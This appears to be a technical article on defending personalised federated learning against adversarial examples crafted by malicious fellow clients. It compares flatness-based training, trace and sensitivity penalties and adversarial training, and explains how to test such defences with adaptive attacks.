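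FedRep doesn't give clients a common head, so the attacker lacks a complete global model. The attacker could train a head on other data or cooperate with other malicious clients. If three malicious clients average their gradients in the d = 2 case, the gain rises from 0.45 to 0.65, because the private components of their gradients partly cancel.

Real gradients will not divide this neatly, but a federation that raises parameter sensitivity should test attacks crafted on every model a client can obtain. Measuring transfer only between the clients' final personalised models could show a large improvement that a slightly more careful attacker would undo.

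### The argument for lowering it

*Sharpness-aware minimisation*, or SAM, is the best-known method for making a model less sensitive to its parameters. Each training step has two stages. The client first moves the parameters a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest:

e = ρ ∇L(w) / ‖∇L(w)‖₂

It then computes the gradient at this worse point and uses it to update the original parameters:

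w ← w − η ∇L(w + e)

All gradients here are with respect to w. The loss is high a short distance from the bottom of a narrow dip, so training avoids such dips and settles in a *flat minimum*, a region where the loss stays low as the parameters change. Each training step takes two forward and backward passes instead of one.

Flatness should help with averaging. Suppose two clients' losses depend on one parameter, with minima at −0.5 and +0.5 and curvature h. The average of their parameters is 0, where each client's loss is h/8 above its minimum. This gap is 0.125 when h = 1 and 2 when h = 16. Researchers have built SAM into personalised federated methods to improve accuracy and to resist backdoors.

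The effect on accuracy for new data is less certain. SAM often improves it, but Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon note in *Going Further* (2023) that researchers dispute how sharpness relates to generalisation. In their results with a ResNet18 on ImageNet, the effect depends on ρ. Ordinary training reached an accuracy of 69.84%, SAM with its original ρ of 0.05 reached 70.29%, and SAM with a much larger ρ reached 67.89%.

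Robustness is also an argument for lowering parameter sensitivity. *Adversarial weight perturbation* adds worst-case parameter changes to adversarial training, which has improved accuracy under white-box attack. Parameter changes and input changes can have the same effect on a network. For example, a weight of 4 in the first layer turns an input of 0.5 into a signal of 2. Raising either the weight by 0.1 or the input by 0.0125 changes the signal to 2.05, so a model that tolerates the weight change also tolerates the input change.

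A client can't rely on this effect without adversarial training. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether regularising the parameters also makes the loss smoother in the input, and found that it does, but that the effect is marginal and unstable. SAM is therefore a poor substitute for input noise or a trace penalty for shrinking the victim's input gradient.

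### Flat models make better surrogates

Lowering sensitivity has a drawback that matters when the attacker is a fellow client. Gubri and colleagues trained image networks in different ways and used each as a surrogate to attack ten ordinarily trained victim models per dataset. The table gives average success rates in per cent for a ResNet50 surrogate when the attack can change each colour value by at most 4/255. Training cost is relative to ordinary training.

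| Training of the surrogate | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | Training cost on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, to the end | 17.81 | 56.06 | 1 |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 19.97 | 70.16 | 0.36 |
| Average of parameters from the last quarter of training | 20.83 | 60.26 | 1 |
| Adversarial training with tiny perturbations | 49.74 | 62.45 | 8 |
| SAM with a large ρ | 48.75 | 85.50 | 2 |

SAM with ρ = 0.3, six times the original value, raised the success rate by about 31 percentage points on ImageNet and 29 on CIFAR-10. The gain probably did not come simply from a more accurate surrogate, since large values of ρ lowered accuracy on ImageNet.

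Changes during ordinary training fit the same explanation. Gubri and colleagues measured sharpness throughout training on CIFAR-10 and found that whenever they cut the learning rate, sharpness dropped abruptly and attack success peaked. As training continued, the loss kept falling, but sharpness slowly rose again and the attacks transferred less well. When they moved the cut to another point in training, the peak moved with it.

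They also examined a rival explanation, that networks learn robust features early and brittle ones later. If that were the cause, surrogates trained mainly on brittle features should get better with longer training, but they peaked early, just like surrogates trained mainly on robust features. Weight decay beyond the usual strength made attacks transfer less, so not every kind of regularisation helps the attacker. But SAM may have effects other than reducing sharpness, so these experiments don't prove that sharpness alone is responsible.

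Zhang and colleagues attribute a surrogate's usefulness to the smoothness of its loss and the alignment of its gradients with the victim's. They measure smoothness by the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian H, averaged over the data. Adversarial training with a small budget makes the surrogate smoother and its attacks more successful. A larger budget makes it smoother still but less aligned with ordinarily trained victims, and eventually its attacks become less successful. This qualifies the finding by Demontis and colleagues that smoother surrogates are better on average.

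They attribute the lower alignment to the training data, since adversarial training in effect replaces the original data with a shifted version. To test this, they trained surrogates with four common forms of data augmentation, such as blending pairs of images or covering part of an image. All four lowered gradient alignment and made the attacks less successful, even when they improved the surrogate's accuracy. This suggests that each client in a federation could use a different augmentation, which would be a gentler way to separate clients than making their models fragile. An attacker could respond by training on several augmentations, so this defence would need testing like any other.

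Zhang and colleagues then compared penalties on the input gradient and the Jacobian with SAM and another parameter regulariser. The input penalties produced smoother models, but attacks generated on these models did not always transfer better than attacks generated on SAM models. SAM's advantage was that its models' input gradients agreed more closely with those of models from every kind of training in the study. The best surrogates combined SAM with one of the input penalties, and their attacks also worked against three commercial image-recognition services. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) has since derived a bound that also links transfer to flatness and to the discrepancy between models.

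### When every client trains the same way

The victims in these experiments were mostly ordinary models, but in a federation the attacker's surrogate gets the same training as the victims. If all clients train with a Jacobian penalty and SAM, the malicious client gets, with no extra effort, the combination that Zhang and colleagues recommend to attackers.

The victims benefit too, so the net effect depends on how much the victim's gradient shrinks and how much its alignment with the attacker's gradient rises. In an invented federation without defences, the victim's gradient has length 1 and its alignment with the attacker's gradient is 0.4, so the transferred gain under an L2 budget of ε is 0.40ε. Suppose a trace penalty halves the length of the victim's gradient but raises the alignment to 0.7, because all the models are now smoother. The gain falls only slightly, to 0.35ε. If adding SAM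 raises the alignment to 0.85 and leaves the length unchanged, the gain becomes 0.43ε, slightly worse than with no defence.

This is the best argument for raising parameter sensitivity, as Fan and Chen's abstract proposes. The trace penalty reduces the damage that a well-aligned attack can do, and a term that raises sensitivity could stop the penalty from making the clients' gradients too similar. If the sensitivity term kept the alignment at 0.4 without lengthening the gradient, the gain would be 0.20ε. This is one possible reason for combining the two terms, but it isn't given in their abstract.

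However, the attacker can take part honestly until training ends, then flatten its own copy of the sharp model that the defence gives it. LGV, an attack by Gubri and colleagues, trains a finished model for a few more epochs at a high learning rate and uses the models it passes through as surrogates. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, LGV reached a success rate of 53.5% starting from the ordinary ResNet50, compared with 17.81% for attacks crafted on that network alone. A client with only 50 images probably couldn't achieve such a gain, but a hospital with a large archive might come closer.

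Even a client with little data can keep the models it received in earlier rounds, which may be flatter than the final one. On CIFAR-10, stopping ordinary training early raised attack success from 56% to 70%. A client that left before the last round has only these earlier models. They are also further from the victim's current parameters, which makes the attack harder, so a tester should try several of them.

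Lowering parameter sensitivity gives every attacker a better surrogate, including one who only attacks their own model. Raising it hinders that attacker, but a more determined one can flatten the surrogate or use the global model. Raising sensitivity would still be useful against clients who lack the knowledge or data to do this.

### What a more sensitive model costs

A sensitive model is also harder to train. For a quadratic loss with curvature h, gradient descent diverges if the step size exceeds 2/h. Suppose the loss has curvature 1 along one parameter direction and 10 along another, and the client uses a step size of 0.1. The client needs 44 steps to reduce its distance from the minimum along the flatter direction to 1% of the starting value. If the defence raises the larger curvature to 100 and the client cuts its step size to 0.01, it needs 459 steps. For the shared parameters, the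 additional steps require either more communication with the server or more local training between averages. More local training lets the clients drift further apart, and *Elastic Aggregation* identifies such drift as a cause of unstable and slow convergence in FedAvg on non-IID data.

Limiting the term to private parameters avoids most of the harm to averaging, but those parameters still have to work with the shared ones. *PPFL*, which examines models split into shared and personalised parts, finds that joining the parts can create a "steep cliff of high loss". This often reduces performance more than ordinary drift between clients does. A more sensitive head would probably steepen that cliff, since the shared layers change in every round while the head stays on the client. FedRep reduces the problem by retraining the head at the start of each round in which the client takes part.

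Rounding causes similar damage. Phones often store parameters with few bits to save memory, which is called *quantisation*. If the allowed values are a distance s apart, rounding errors have a variance of about s²/12 and raise the average loss by roughly

(s²/24) tr(H_w)

where H_w is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. Take parameters between −1 and 1 and a trace of 1,000. With 8 bits, the loss rises by only 0.003, but with 4 bits it rises by 0.74. If the defence increases the trace to 10,000, the 8-bit version still works, with a rise of 0.03. For 4 bits the formula gives 7.4, which is too large for the approximation to be accurate but is a clear sign that the model would fail. An operator who plans to quantise the models should therefore measure clean accuracy after quantisation, not before.

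Noise added to updates to protect privacy has the same effect, with its variance in place of s²/12. Higher sensitivity in the shared parameters also makes poisoning easier, because a smaller malicious update does the same damage, so some defences against poisoning train the shared model to remain stable when its parameters change. A federation that faces both poisoning and transferred attacks would have to keep the shared layers stable and raise sensitivity only in the private ones.

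### Low transfer as a sign of bias

Poor transfer between two models is not always desirable. In *Personalized Federated Learning with Spurious Features*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) encourage adversarial examples to transfer from the global model to the personalised ones. They worry that fine-tuning teaches clients *spurious features*, which predict the label in one client's data but not elsewhere. A model trained on photographs of climbers may learn to recognise rocky cliffs and then fail on climbers in an ice-covered landscape.

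In one experiment, Wang and colleagues coloured handwritten digits so that red went with 0 in one environment and with 1 in the other. Each client had digits from only one environment. The global model learned from both, which made colour a less reliable clue. When clients fine-tuned it, the personalised models began to rely on colour within a few batches, and the gap between their accuracy in their client's environment and in the other one grew. At the same time, fewer of the adversarial examples that fooled the global model also fooled the personalised models.

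In a two-class linear model of the earlier example, the input gradient is a multiple of the weights. Suppose the global model gives shape a weight of 1 and colour a weight of 0.2, and fine-tuning changes these to 0.5 and 1.1. The cosine between the two models' gradients is then 0.58, which would look like an improvement in a test of gradient alignment. But the client is harder to fool only because it now relies mostly on colour, and it will make more mistakes wherever the colours differ.

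Wang and colleagues therefore tried to keep transfer high during fine-tuning. Adding the global model's adversarial examples to the training data, with the wrong labels they had produced, increased transfer, but the accuracy gap still doubled from 0.06 to 0.12. They then derived conditions under which keeping transfer high does limit reliance on spurious features, and used those conditions to build an improved method. Across four image datasets, this method reduced the accuracy gap from 18.38% to 3.42% and improved accuracy over the combined environments by 4.48%.

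This method has an obvious security drawback, because it keeps the personalised models vulnerable to adversarial examples made on the global model, which every client receives, including any malicious one. An operator who wants to limit both bias and attacks has more reason to shrink the victim's input gradient, through noise or a trace penalty, than to turn it away from the global model's gradient.

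If transfer falls after an operator raises parameter sensitivity, the operator can test whether bias is part of the reason by running each personalised model on unaltered inputs from other clients that hold the same classes. If the model's accuracy drops on those inputs but not on its own client's data, it has probably moved towards features that work only locally.

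## Combining the defences: training procedure, reported gains and accuracy cost

Fan and Chen combine input noise, a trace penalty and a parameter-sensitivity term, but the full text of their paper does not appear to be openly available. The abstract gives no loss formula, accuracy for the defended models, comparison with adversarial training, test of each component alone or running time. The training procedure below therefore combines general forms of the three terms and may differ from theirs.

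### One training step

Let u be the parameters that a client shares and v those that it keeps private. For an image x with label y, the client minimises

L(x + ξ, y) + (λ/2) · T − β · S

Here L is the ordinary task loss, ξ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and T is an estimate of tr(JᵀJ), the squared size of the network's Jacobian at the noisy image. S measures parameter sensitivity and has a minus sign because the client wants it to be large. One suitable choice is

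S = 1 − cos(g, g′)

where g is the input gradient at the current parameters and g′ is the input gradient after a small random change e to the private parameters. S therefore measures how far a change in v turns the direction of the gradient, which matters most against a fellow client with a different v. It also can't exceed 2. Many other measures of sensitivity have no upper limit, so a client that subtracted one of them could lower its total loss without end by making the model more and more fragile.

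For each batch, the client does the following:

1. Draw fresh noise ξ for every image and add it.
2. Run the network on the noisy images to get the scores z and the task loss L.
3. Draw a vector r with one entry of +1 or −1 per class, and differentiate r · z with respect to the input. The squared length of the result is T.
4. Compute g. Add e to v, run the network again on the same noisy images, compute g′ and S, and remove e.
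5. Update both sets of parameters:

   u ← u − η ∇_u(L + (λ/2)T)

   v ← v − η ∇_v(L + (λ/2)T − βS)

After the last batch of the round, the client sends u to the server and keeps v. Step 4 must reuse the noise from step 2. With new noise, g′ would differ from g partly because the images had changed, and S would be too large.

If L = 0.40, T = 12, λ = 0.01, β = 0.5 and the cosine between g and g′ is 0.9, the trace penalty adds 0.06 and the sensitivity term subtracts 0.05, giving a total of 0.41. The total is close to the task loss even though both terms affect the update, so the client should log the task loss and the two terms separately.

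Making e proportional to the size of the private layer prevents the client from raising S by rescaling the network, but training can still raise S without making the model any harder to attack. For example, suppose a head with two classes has weight vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Adding 10 to the first entry of both vectors raises both scores equally, so it changes neither the probabilities nor the input gradient. However, the norm of the head grows from 1.4 to 14.2, so e grows tenfold and S rises. The client can prevent this by subtracting the average of the class vectors from each of them before measuring the head's size.

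### Which parameters each term changes

Noise and the trace penalty act on every layer, since the Jacobian depends on the whole network. The sensitivity term acts only on the private parameters, which are the head in FedRep, the batch-normalisation layers in FedBN and the whole personalised model in Ditto.

FedRep trains the head and the representation in turn. The client can use all three terms while it trains the head, and only noise and the trace penalty while it trains the representation.

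The division also determines how many clients have to cooperate. If 100 equally large clients average their shared layers and only one applies the trace penalty, its changes to those layers have a weight of 1/100 in the average. The shared layers of FedRep and FedBN will therefore become much flatter only if most clients apply the penalty. Under Ditto, a client trains its whole personalised model itself and can defend it even if the others do nothing. The pull towards the undefended global model counteracts this defence, so the client may have to weaken the pull and accept less help from other clients' data.

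FedBN needs a correction because its batch-normalisation layers estimate the spread of their inputs during training and divide by it at prediction time. If such a layer receives pixel values with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the client adds noise with σ = 0.05, the layer estimates a standard deviation of √(0.01 + 0.0025), or about 0.112. When the client later classifies images without noise, their contrast after this layer is about 11% too low. For images with a standard deviation of 0.25, the error is 2%. The client can correct the error by re-estimating the spread on clean images after training, which requires no gradient computations.

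### Overlap and conflict between the terms

Noise and the trace penalty both flatten the model, so their effects partly overlap. The penalty does most of the flattening near confidently classified images, and the noise is worth keeping mainly for its effect further from them.

Noise and the sensitivity term can work against each other. In FedBN, the private layers rescale and shift the network's internal signals. Changing the shift in a layer near the input has much the same effect as adding a constant to the image. Noise trains the model to tolerate small changes to the image, while the sensitivity term rewards it for reacting to small changes in that layer. The conflict is probably weaker in FedRep, where the private parameters are near the output.

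The trace penalty shrinks the Jacobian and the sensitivity term S depends on the gradient's direction, but the two can still interfere in practice. As the model becomes confident, its input gradient becomes very small. In 16-bit arithmetic, the smallest positive number is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the square of a gradient entry of 0.0001 rounds to zero and the cosine becomes meaningless. The client can avoid this by calculating S from the gradient of the correct class's score margin, which doesn't shrink with confidence.

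Sharpness is a measure of sensitivity that takes less computation, but a client that maximises it also moves its model to a point with a higher task loss. Suppose that the task loss is ½hv², where v is a private parameter and h is the curvature. Let S be the largest rise in this loss from a change of size ρ in v. The combined loss, ½hv² − βS, is lowest at a distance of βρ from zero, where the task loss is ½hβ²ρ² above its minimum. With β = 1 and ρ = 0.05, the increase is 0.00125 if h is 1 and 0.125 if h is 100.

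### Choosing the three weights

The best value of each term depends on the values of the others. Testing every combination of four values each of σ, λ and β takes 64 complete federated training runs, while tuning them one after the other takes 12, plus a few to check neighbouring combinations.

It is sensible to choose σ first, because it alters the images that the other two terms use. The operator then holds σ fixed, raises λ, and afterwards checks whether less noise gives the same robustness. The weight β should come last. It is meant to keep the clients' gradients from becoming too similar, so the operator needs to know how similar they are after adding noise and the trace penalty. If they have not become more similar, there is little reason to add a term that makes the models more fragile.

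The limit on lost accuracy must apply to the whole procedure. If each of the three stages has to keep only 97% of the previous stage's accuracy, the final model could have 0.97³, or about 91%, of the original accuracy. Ross and Doshi-Velez's 97% rule therefore works for the combined defence only if every stage is compared with the undefended federation.

After tuning, the operator should train a model with each of the eight on/off combinations of the three terms. Suppose accuracy under transferred attack is 13% without a defence, 20% with noise alone, 30% with the trace penalty alone and 32% with both. Noise adds seven percentage points on its own but only two when combined with the penalty, so the operator might decide to leave it out. Comparing the full defence with a version that lacks only the sensitivity term would also show whether that term contributes nothing.

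### Computing cost

Steps 2 and 4 each require one forward pass. Computing T, g and g′ requires one backward pass each, and the final update must backpropagate through both forward passes.

| Training method, per batch | Forward runs | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, with or without noise | 1 | 1 |
| Noise and trace penalty | 1 | 2 |
| Noise, trace penalty and sensitivity term | 2 | 5 |
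| Adversarial training with ten-step PGD | 11 | 11 |

If every run and pass took the same time, the complete defence would take 3.5 times as long as ordinary training, and adversarial training would take 11 times as long. The real advantage is probably smaller, because backward passes through earlier gradients take longer than ordinary ones.

Memory use is higher than with the trace penalty alone. The client must keep intermediate values from two forward runs and three backward passes, which may take about five times as much memory as the intermediate values in ordinary training. Computing S on only every fifth batch reduces the average time to about 1.9 times that of ordinary training but doesn't reduce peak memory use.

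Adversarial training can also take less time than the table suggests. Xiong and colleagues have each client craft its adversarial examples once at the start of a round and reuse them. Suppose a client makes one altered copy of each image with ten PGD steps, then trains on both versions for three passes through its data. This takes about 5.3 times as long as ordinary training, compared with 12 times if the client crafted new examples for every batch. The examples become outdated as the model changes during the round, which could make them less useful for training.

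### Adversarial training as the yardstick

The combined defence would have to match what adversarial training already achieves in federations. Xiong and colleagues test federated adversarial training on its own and with a filter on the input. Their filter first applies a singular value decomposition, which writes each image as

x = UΣVᵀ

The image is a sum of simple patterns whose strengths are the diagonal entries of Σ. The filter multiplies each strength by a number that the client learns during training, then reassembles the image. If the multiplier is 0.5, only half of any change to that pattern's strength reaches the network. The filter can thus make the model less sensitive to particular patterns, much as a trace penalty makes it less sensitive to the input as a whole. The mask of multipliers has as many entries as the image, but Σ is zero away from its diagonal, so only 32 of the 1,024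 entries for one colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image have any effect.

The client learns the mask and the network's parameters together by minimising

α L(x, y) + (1 − α) L(x_adv, y) + (μ/2) ‖w − w_global‖²

Both x and x_adv pass through the filter before entering the network. The last term is FedProx's usual penalty for moving away from the global model. Xiong and colleagues set α to 0.5, giving original and adversarial images equal weight. In their algorithm, the clients return their masks to the server along with the parameters, but the server averages only the parameters. Anyone implementing the method has to decide whether to keep the masks private, since doing so would add a small difference between the clients' models.

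Kim and colleagues combine adversarial training with personalisation in pFedDef. They found that federated adversarial training alone brought only limited improvement against insiders, who have white-box access under FedAvg, so pFedDef uses FedEM instead. On CIFAR-10, CelebA and the news articles, pFedDef increased robustness to internal attacks by at least 60% relative to existing methods.

That gain comes from both adversarial training and the change in federated method, so it partly reflects personalisation. FedEM makes specific assumptions about how the clients' data are related and takes a lot of computation. Kim and colleagues suggest that other methods, such as fine-tuning on local data, could replace FedEM if the defence had another way to measure how similar two clients' data are.

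*Lorica*, whose conference version appeared in 2025 under the name Sylva, adapts adversarial training to large pre-trained models. Clients freeze the original parameters and add a *low-rank adapter*, a small correction formed by multiplying two narrow matrices. They freeze one of these matrices, then train and share the other. They keep their classifiers private, much as FedRep's clients keep their heads. For ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer, a client trains and shares about 1 million adapter parameters instead of 85 million. At four bytes each, that reduces an upload from about 339 megabytes to 4.

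Each client generates PGD adversarial examples on its current model and minimises the sum of three losses. The first is the classification loss on these examples, with larger weights for rarer classes. The second penalises differences between the model's outputs on each original image and its adversarial version. The third pulls the client's adapter towards a mixture of the global adapter and the average adapter for a cluster of similar clients.

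The weight for a class with n images is proportional to (1 − γ)/(1 − γⁿ), so the effect of the weighting depends strongly on γ. With γ = 0.99, a class with ten images gets about ten times the weight of a class with 500. With γ = 0.5, the lower end of the range that *Lorica* suggests, the two weights are practically equal. A client with few examples of an important disease would need γ near the upper end of the range for this weighting to help.

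After this joint training, *Lorica* tries to recover clean accuracy by retraining selected layers on unaltered images. A small gating network chooses layers that should improve accuracy without reducing robustness much. In preliminary tests with 15 clients, combining the layers with the lowest individual robustness losses did not always give the best result, because the layers affect one another. The gating network's objective subtracts the robustness loss, so minimising it as printed would favour a less robust model. That sign is worth checking before reimplementing the method.

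*Lorica* reports improvements of up to 35.3% in adversarial robustness and 55.0% in clean accuracy over competing methods, with up to 68 times better communication efficiency. These figures are maximums, so they don't indicate what a typical client gains. The threat model includes white-box attackers, so robustness against a strong white-box attack would also be good evidence of protection from fellow clients.

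### Results side by side

Each pair of figures gives clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, in per cent. The FedProx results come from Xiong and colleagues, who used four transferred attacks, and their figures under attack are the lowest of the four. VGG11 is a standard image network and WRN28 is a larger one. The FedEM row is from Kim and colleagues. The last two rows come from *Lorica*'s preliminary tests of adversarial fine-tuning on a single model, with adapters as the addition. Dashes mark combinations without a directly comparable figure.

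| Method, data and network | Attack and budget | No defence | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with an addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedProx, CIFAR-10, IID, VGG11 | 100 steps, 8/255 | 94.5 / <1 | 93.5 / 78.0 | filter: 92.6 / 79.9 |
| FedProx, CIFAR-10, IID, WRN28 | 100 steps, 8/255 | 88.7 / <1 | 86.0 / 78.2 | filter: 86.4 / 82.5 |
| FedProx, SVHN, IID, VGG11 | 100 steps, 8/255 | 97.8 / <1 | 95.7 / 42.9 | filter: 95.7 / 45.6 |
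| FedProx, SVHN, IID, WRN28 | 100 steps, 8/255 | 96.5 / <1 | 95.7 / 54.9 | filter: 95.5 / 56.5 |
| FedProx, CIFAR-10, non-IID, VGG11 | 100 steps, 8/255 | 87.0 / <1 | 86.1 / 45.1 | filter: 83.6 / 49.9 |
| FedProx, CIFAR-10, non-IID, WRN28 | 100 steps, 8/255 | 75.6 / <1 | 74.5 / 45.7 | filter: 77.5 / 54.1 |
| FedProx, SVHN, non-IID, VGG11 | 100 steps, 8/255 | 95.3 / <1 | 93.6 / 27.4 | filter: 94.1 / 28.5 |
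| FedProx, SVHN, non-IID, WRN28 | 100 steps, 8/255 | 92.5 / <1 | 90.8 / 23.2 | filter: 92.0 / 25.0 |
| FedEM, CIFAR-10, non-IID, 40 clients | insider PGD, 10 steps, L2 budget 4.5 | 76 / 13 | – | pFedDef: relative gain of at least 60% |
| Single model, CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | budget not given with the result | – | 62.1 / 54.4 | adapters: 60.0 / 46.7 |
| Single model, CIFAR-10, ViT-B | budget not given with the result | – | 64.4 / 59.0 | adapters: 69.4 / 62.1 |

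Results can reasonably be compared within a row, where the data, network and attack stay the same, but not between the three groups of experiments, which differ in attack, budget and kind of federation. For example, the ResNet18's 54.4% and the VGG11's 78.0% are not evidence that the ResNet18 is less robust.

In Xiong and colleagues' tests, adversarial training provides most of the protection. It raises accuracy under attack from below 1% to between 23% and 78%, and lowers clean accuracy by only 0.8 to 2.7 percentage points. The filter adds another 1.1 to 8.4 points under attack. Its effect on clean accuracy ranges from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 3.0, and both extremes occur on non-IID CIFAR-10 with different networks.

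With adversarial training, moving from evenly divided (IID) to uneven (non-IID) data lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 11 points and accuracy under attack by 16 to 33 points, depending on the dataset and network. Xiong and colleagues' theory predicts that attacks transfer less well between clients with different data, but in these tests any such benefit was much smaller than the harm that uneven data did to the defence. The comparison is imperfect because clients made one pass through their data per round in the IID tests and three in the non-IID tests. The non-IID tables also omit which of three degrees of unevenness was used. Even so, results on evenly divided data are a poor guide to how well the defence works in a personalised federation.

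The highest robust accuracies also warrant caution. Xiong and colleagues' upper bound, a centrally trained VGG11, has a clean accuracy of 95.7% on CIFAR-10 and keeps at least 93.4% under all four attacks, so the altered images barely affect it. Xiong and colleagues do not specify whether the attacker's surrogate had the same defence as the victim's model, as a real insider's would.

The effects of adversarially training only the adapters depend on the network. On ResNet18, it lowers accuracy under attack by 7.6 points. On ViT-B, it raises clean accuracy by 5.1 points and accuracy under attack by 3.1, and reduces memory use from 4.86 to 1.57 gigabytes. On ViT-L, a larger transformer, it also shortens each pass through the data by 31%. Adapters therefore look attractive for clients that already use a large pre-trained model, but not for those with a small network like ResNet18.

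### Relative gains and percentage points

Two papers in this comparison report gains of about 60%, but the figures measure different things. Xiong and colleagues report an improvement of roughly 60% over undefended FedProx for SVHN with VGG11. This is a difference in percentage points, since accuracy under one attack rose from below 1% to 61.6%, a relative increase of more than sixtyfold.

The 60% gain that Kim and colleagues report is relative. If federated adversarial training leaves 20% accuracy under attack, a 60% relative gain raises it to 32%, or by 12 points. If it leaves 40%, the same gain raises it to 64%, or by 24 points. A large relative gain can therefore leave a federation with low robust accuracy, so an operator needs both the baseline and the improved accuracy to judge the defence.

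### When the lost accuracy is worth it

How much clean accuracy to give up depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose that a defence lowers clean accuracy by a points and raises accuracy under attack by b points. If every error does the same harm, the defence reduces total errors once the share of attacked inputs exceeds

a / (a + b)

For VGG11 on non-IID CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 0.9 points and raises accuracy under attack by about 44 points, so it is worthwhile if more than about 2% of inputs are attacks. Adding the filter lowers clean accuracy by another 2.6 points and raises accuracy under attack by 4.8, so the filter is worthwhile only if attacks make up more than 35% of inputs. With WRN28 on the same data, the filter raises both accuracies, so it is worthwhile at any attack rate. These thresholds should be lower if attackers choose inputs where an error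 does unusual harm, such as a fraudulent payment or a dangerous message.

These calculations cover only one strength of each defence, because Xiong and colleagues report results only for α = 0.5. Lowering α puts more weight on adversarial images, which would normally reduce clean accuracy somewhat. To compare the three-term defence fairly with adversarial training, an operator should train both at several strengths, plot clean accuracy against accuracy under the same attack, and compare versions with equal clean accuracy. Both methods should also have the same total training time. Otherwise the comparison ignores the three-term defence's lower computation, which could be its main advantage on a phone.

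## Testing whether the measured robustness is real

A defence can score well because the attack failed to find damaging inputs that exist within the budget. Suppose a client rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before its network sees the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the input gradient is zero almost everywhere. FGSM and PGD then leave the image unchanged, and robust accuracy equals clean accuracy. But a pixel of 0.53 rounds to 0.5, and raising it by 8/255, to about 0.561, makes it round to 0.6. The network receives a change of 0.1, about three times the budget. An attacker can find such changes by computing the gradient as if the rounding step passed values through unchanged, then checking the result on the real model.

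Researchers call this effect *gradient masking*. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) traced it to operations without a useful derivative (such as rounding), to randomness, and to gradients that vanish or explode. Of nine defences accepted at one machine-learning conference, it found that seven relied on masked gradients, and its attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) circumvented thirteen more, although the original evaluations had already tried adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. It concluded that testers have to design a new attack for each defence.

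Some recent papers on federated learning don't follow this advice but do limit their claims. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) tests defences against backdoors. One defence, Krum, keeps only the client update closest to the others, and it cut the backdoor's success rate from 94.9% to 6.4%. The paper claims this protection only against the fixed trigger it tested, and cites an attack, tailored to such defences, with success rates of up to 97%.

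Each component needs a different test. Noise at prediction time can mask gradients through randomness, and a trace penalty can mask them by flattening the loss right around the data. A parameter-sensitivity term could cause a related problem, since it leaves the victim's own gradient intact and makes other clients' gradients less aligned with it.

### Averaging gradients over noise draws

If a model adds noise before classifying, the gradient from one draw is partly random, and an attack that follows it wastes part of its budget. The remedy is to average over n draws:

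g_avg = (1/n) Σ_i ∇ₓL(x + ξ_i, y)

Suppose the random part of a single gradient is three times as long as the expected gradient and nearly at right angles to it. The cosine between g_avg, the mean of n draws, and the expected gradient is then about 1/√(1 + 9/n), which is 0.32 for one draw, 0.83 for 20 and 0.96 for 100. A PGD attack with 100 steps and 20 draws per step needs 2,000 gradient computations per image, which an attacker can run on its own machine with no time limit. One draw per step is less effective, though the errors partly cancel over many steps. A tester should keep raising n until the attack's success rate stops growing.

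The victim's answer is also random, so the tester should run each finished adversarial example through the victim many times and report the average success rate. If the deployed model takes a vote over several noisy copies of the input, the test should use the same number of copies.

If a client trains with noise but classifies clean images, its model is deterministic at test time, so ordinary PGD can compute exact gradients. Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input may still help an attacker who uses the model as a surrogate, because it favours perturbations that work across a neighbourhood of the input.

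### Attacks that need no gradients

Suppose that after training with a strong penalty, a model's loss stays constant until the input has moved by 0.01 and rises steeply beyond that. The gradient at the original image is zero, so PGD started there never moves. Starting PGD from a random point within the budget may be enough to find the slope. A more thorough test estimates the slope from loss values at a distance h on either side of the image, along a random direction v:

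(L(x + hv, y) − L(x − hv, y)) / (2h)

With h = 0.02, this estimate uses points beyond the flat region. Multiplying each slope by its direction and averaging over many directions gives an approximate gradient. For a CIFAR-10 image, using 1,000 directions takes 2,000 forward passes and gives a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the true gradient.

An attack can also use only the predicted class. It starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and moves it towards the original in small steps, keeping only steps that preserve the wrong label. If the final image is within the perturbation budget, it is an adversarial example, even if the model's gradients are misleading.

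The operator should run these attacks directly on the victim's model. If they succeed on images where PGD failed, the PGD result overstated the model's robustness. They take far more computation than PGD, so it is sensible to test only a few hundred of those images. A quicker first check is to repeat PGD with the loss replaced by the correct class's lead over the highest other score, since that lead does not level off as the model becomes confident.

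Kim and colleagues tested only untargeted gradient-based attacks. They expect their results to carry over to other attacks because the distances between the clients' decision boundaries follow the same trends. That is reasonable for comparing federated methods, but measuring those distances can't show whether a gradient-based attack missed an adversarial example.

### Choosing the surrogate

White-box tests can show whether noise and the trace penalty work, but a sensitivity term that only makes clients' gradients point in different directions may not affect the test results. An adaptive attacker would change the surrogate instead. After taking part in federated training honestly, it keeps training its private parameters with the sensitivity weight β set to zero, so that it minimises only the task loss and the trace penalty. It can also use SAM for this extra training to flatten the surrogate.

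The tester should try several surrogates:

- the attacker's personalised model as the defence left it
- the same model after further training without the sensitivity term
- a model that the attacker trained on its own data without any of the three terms
- the global model, if clients receive one

An attacker may do better with a surrogate that keeps part of the defence than with one that removes all of it. An ordinary model's gradients may match those of a smoothed victim poorly, in which case a surrogate with the trace penalty but without the sensitivity term would be more dangerous. The entry in the transfer table should be the highest success rate over all these surrogates, provided the attacker can choose among them without access to the victim.

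An attacker who has to train a substitute model from scratch can still do considerable damage. Li and colleagues reached an attack success rate of over 80% with a substitute trained on only 3% of the clients' data. In a federation of 40 clients with equal amounts of data, two malicious clients hold 5% of it.

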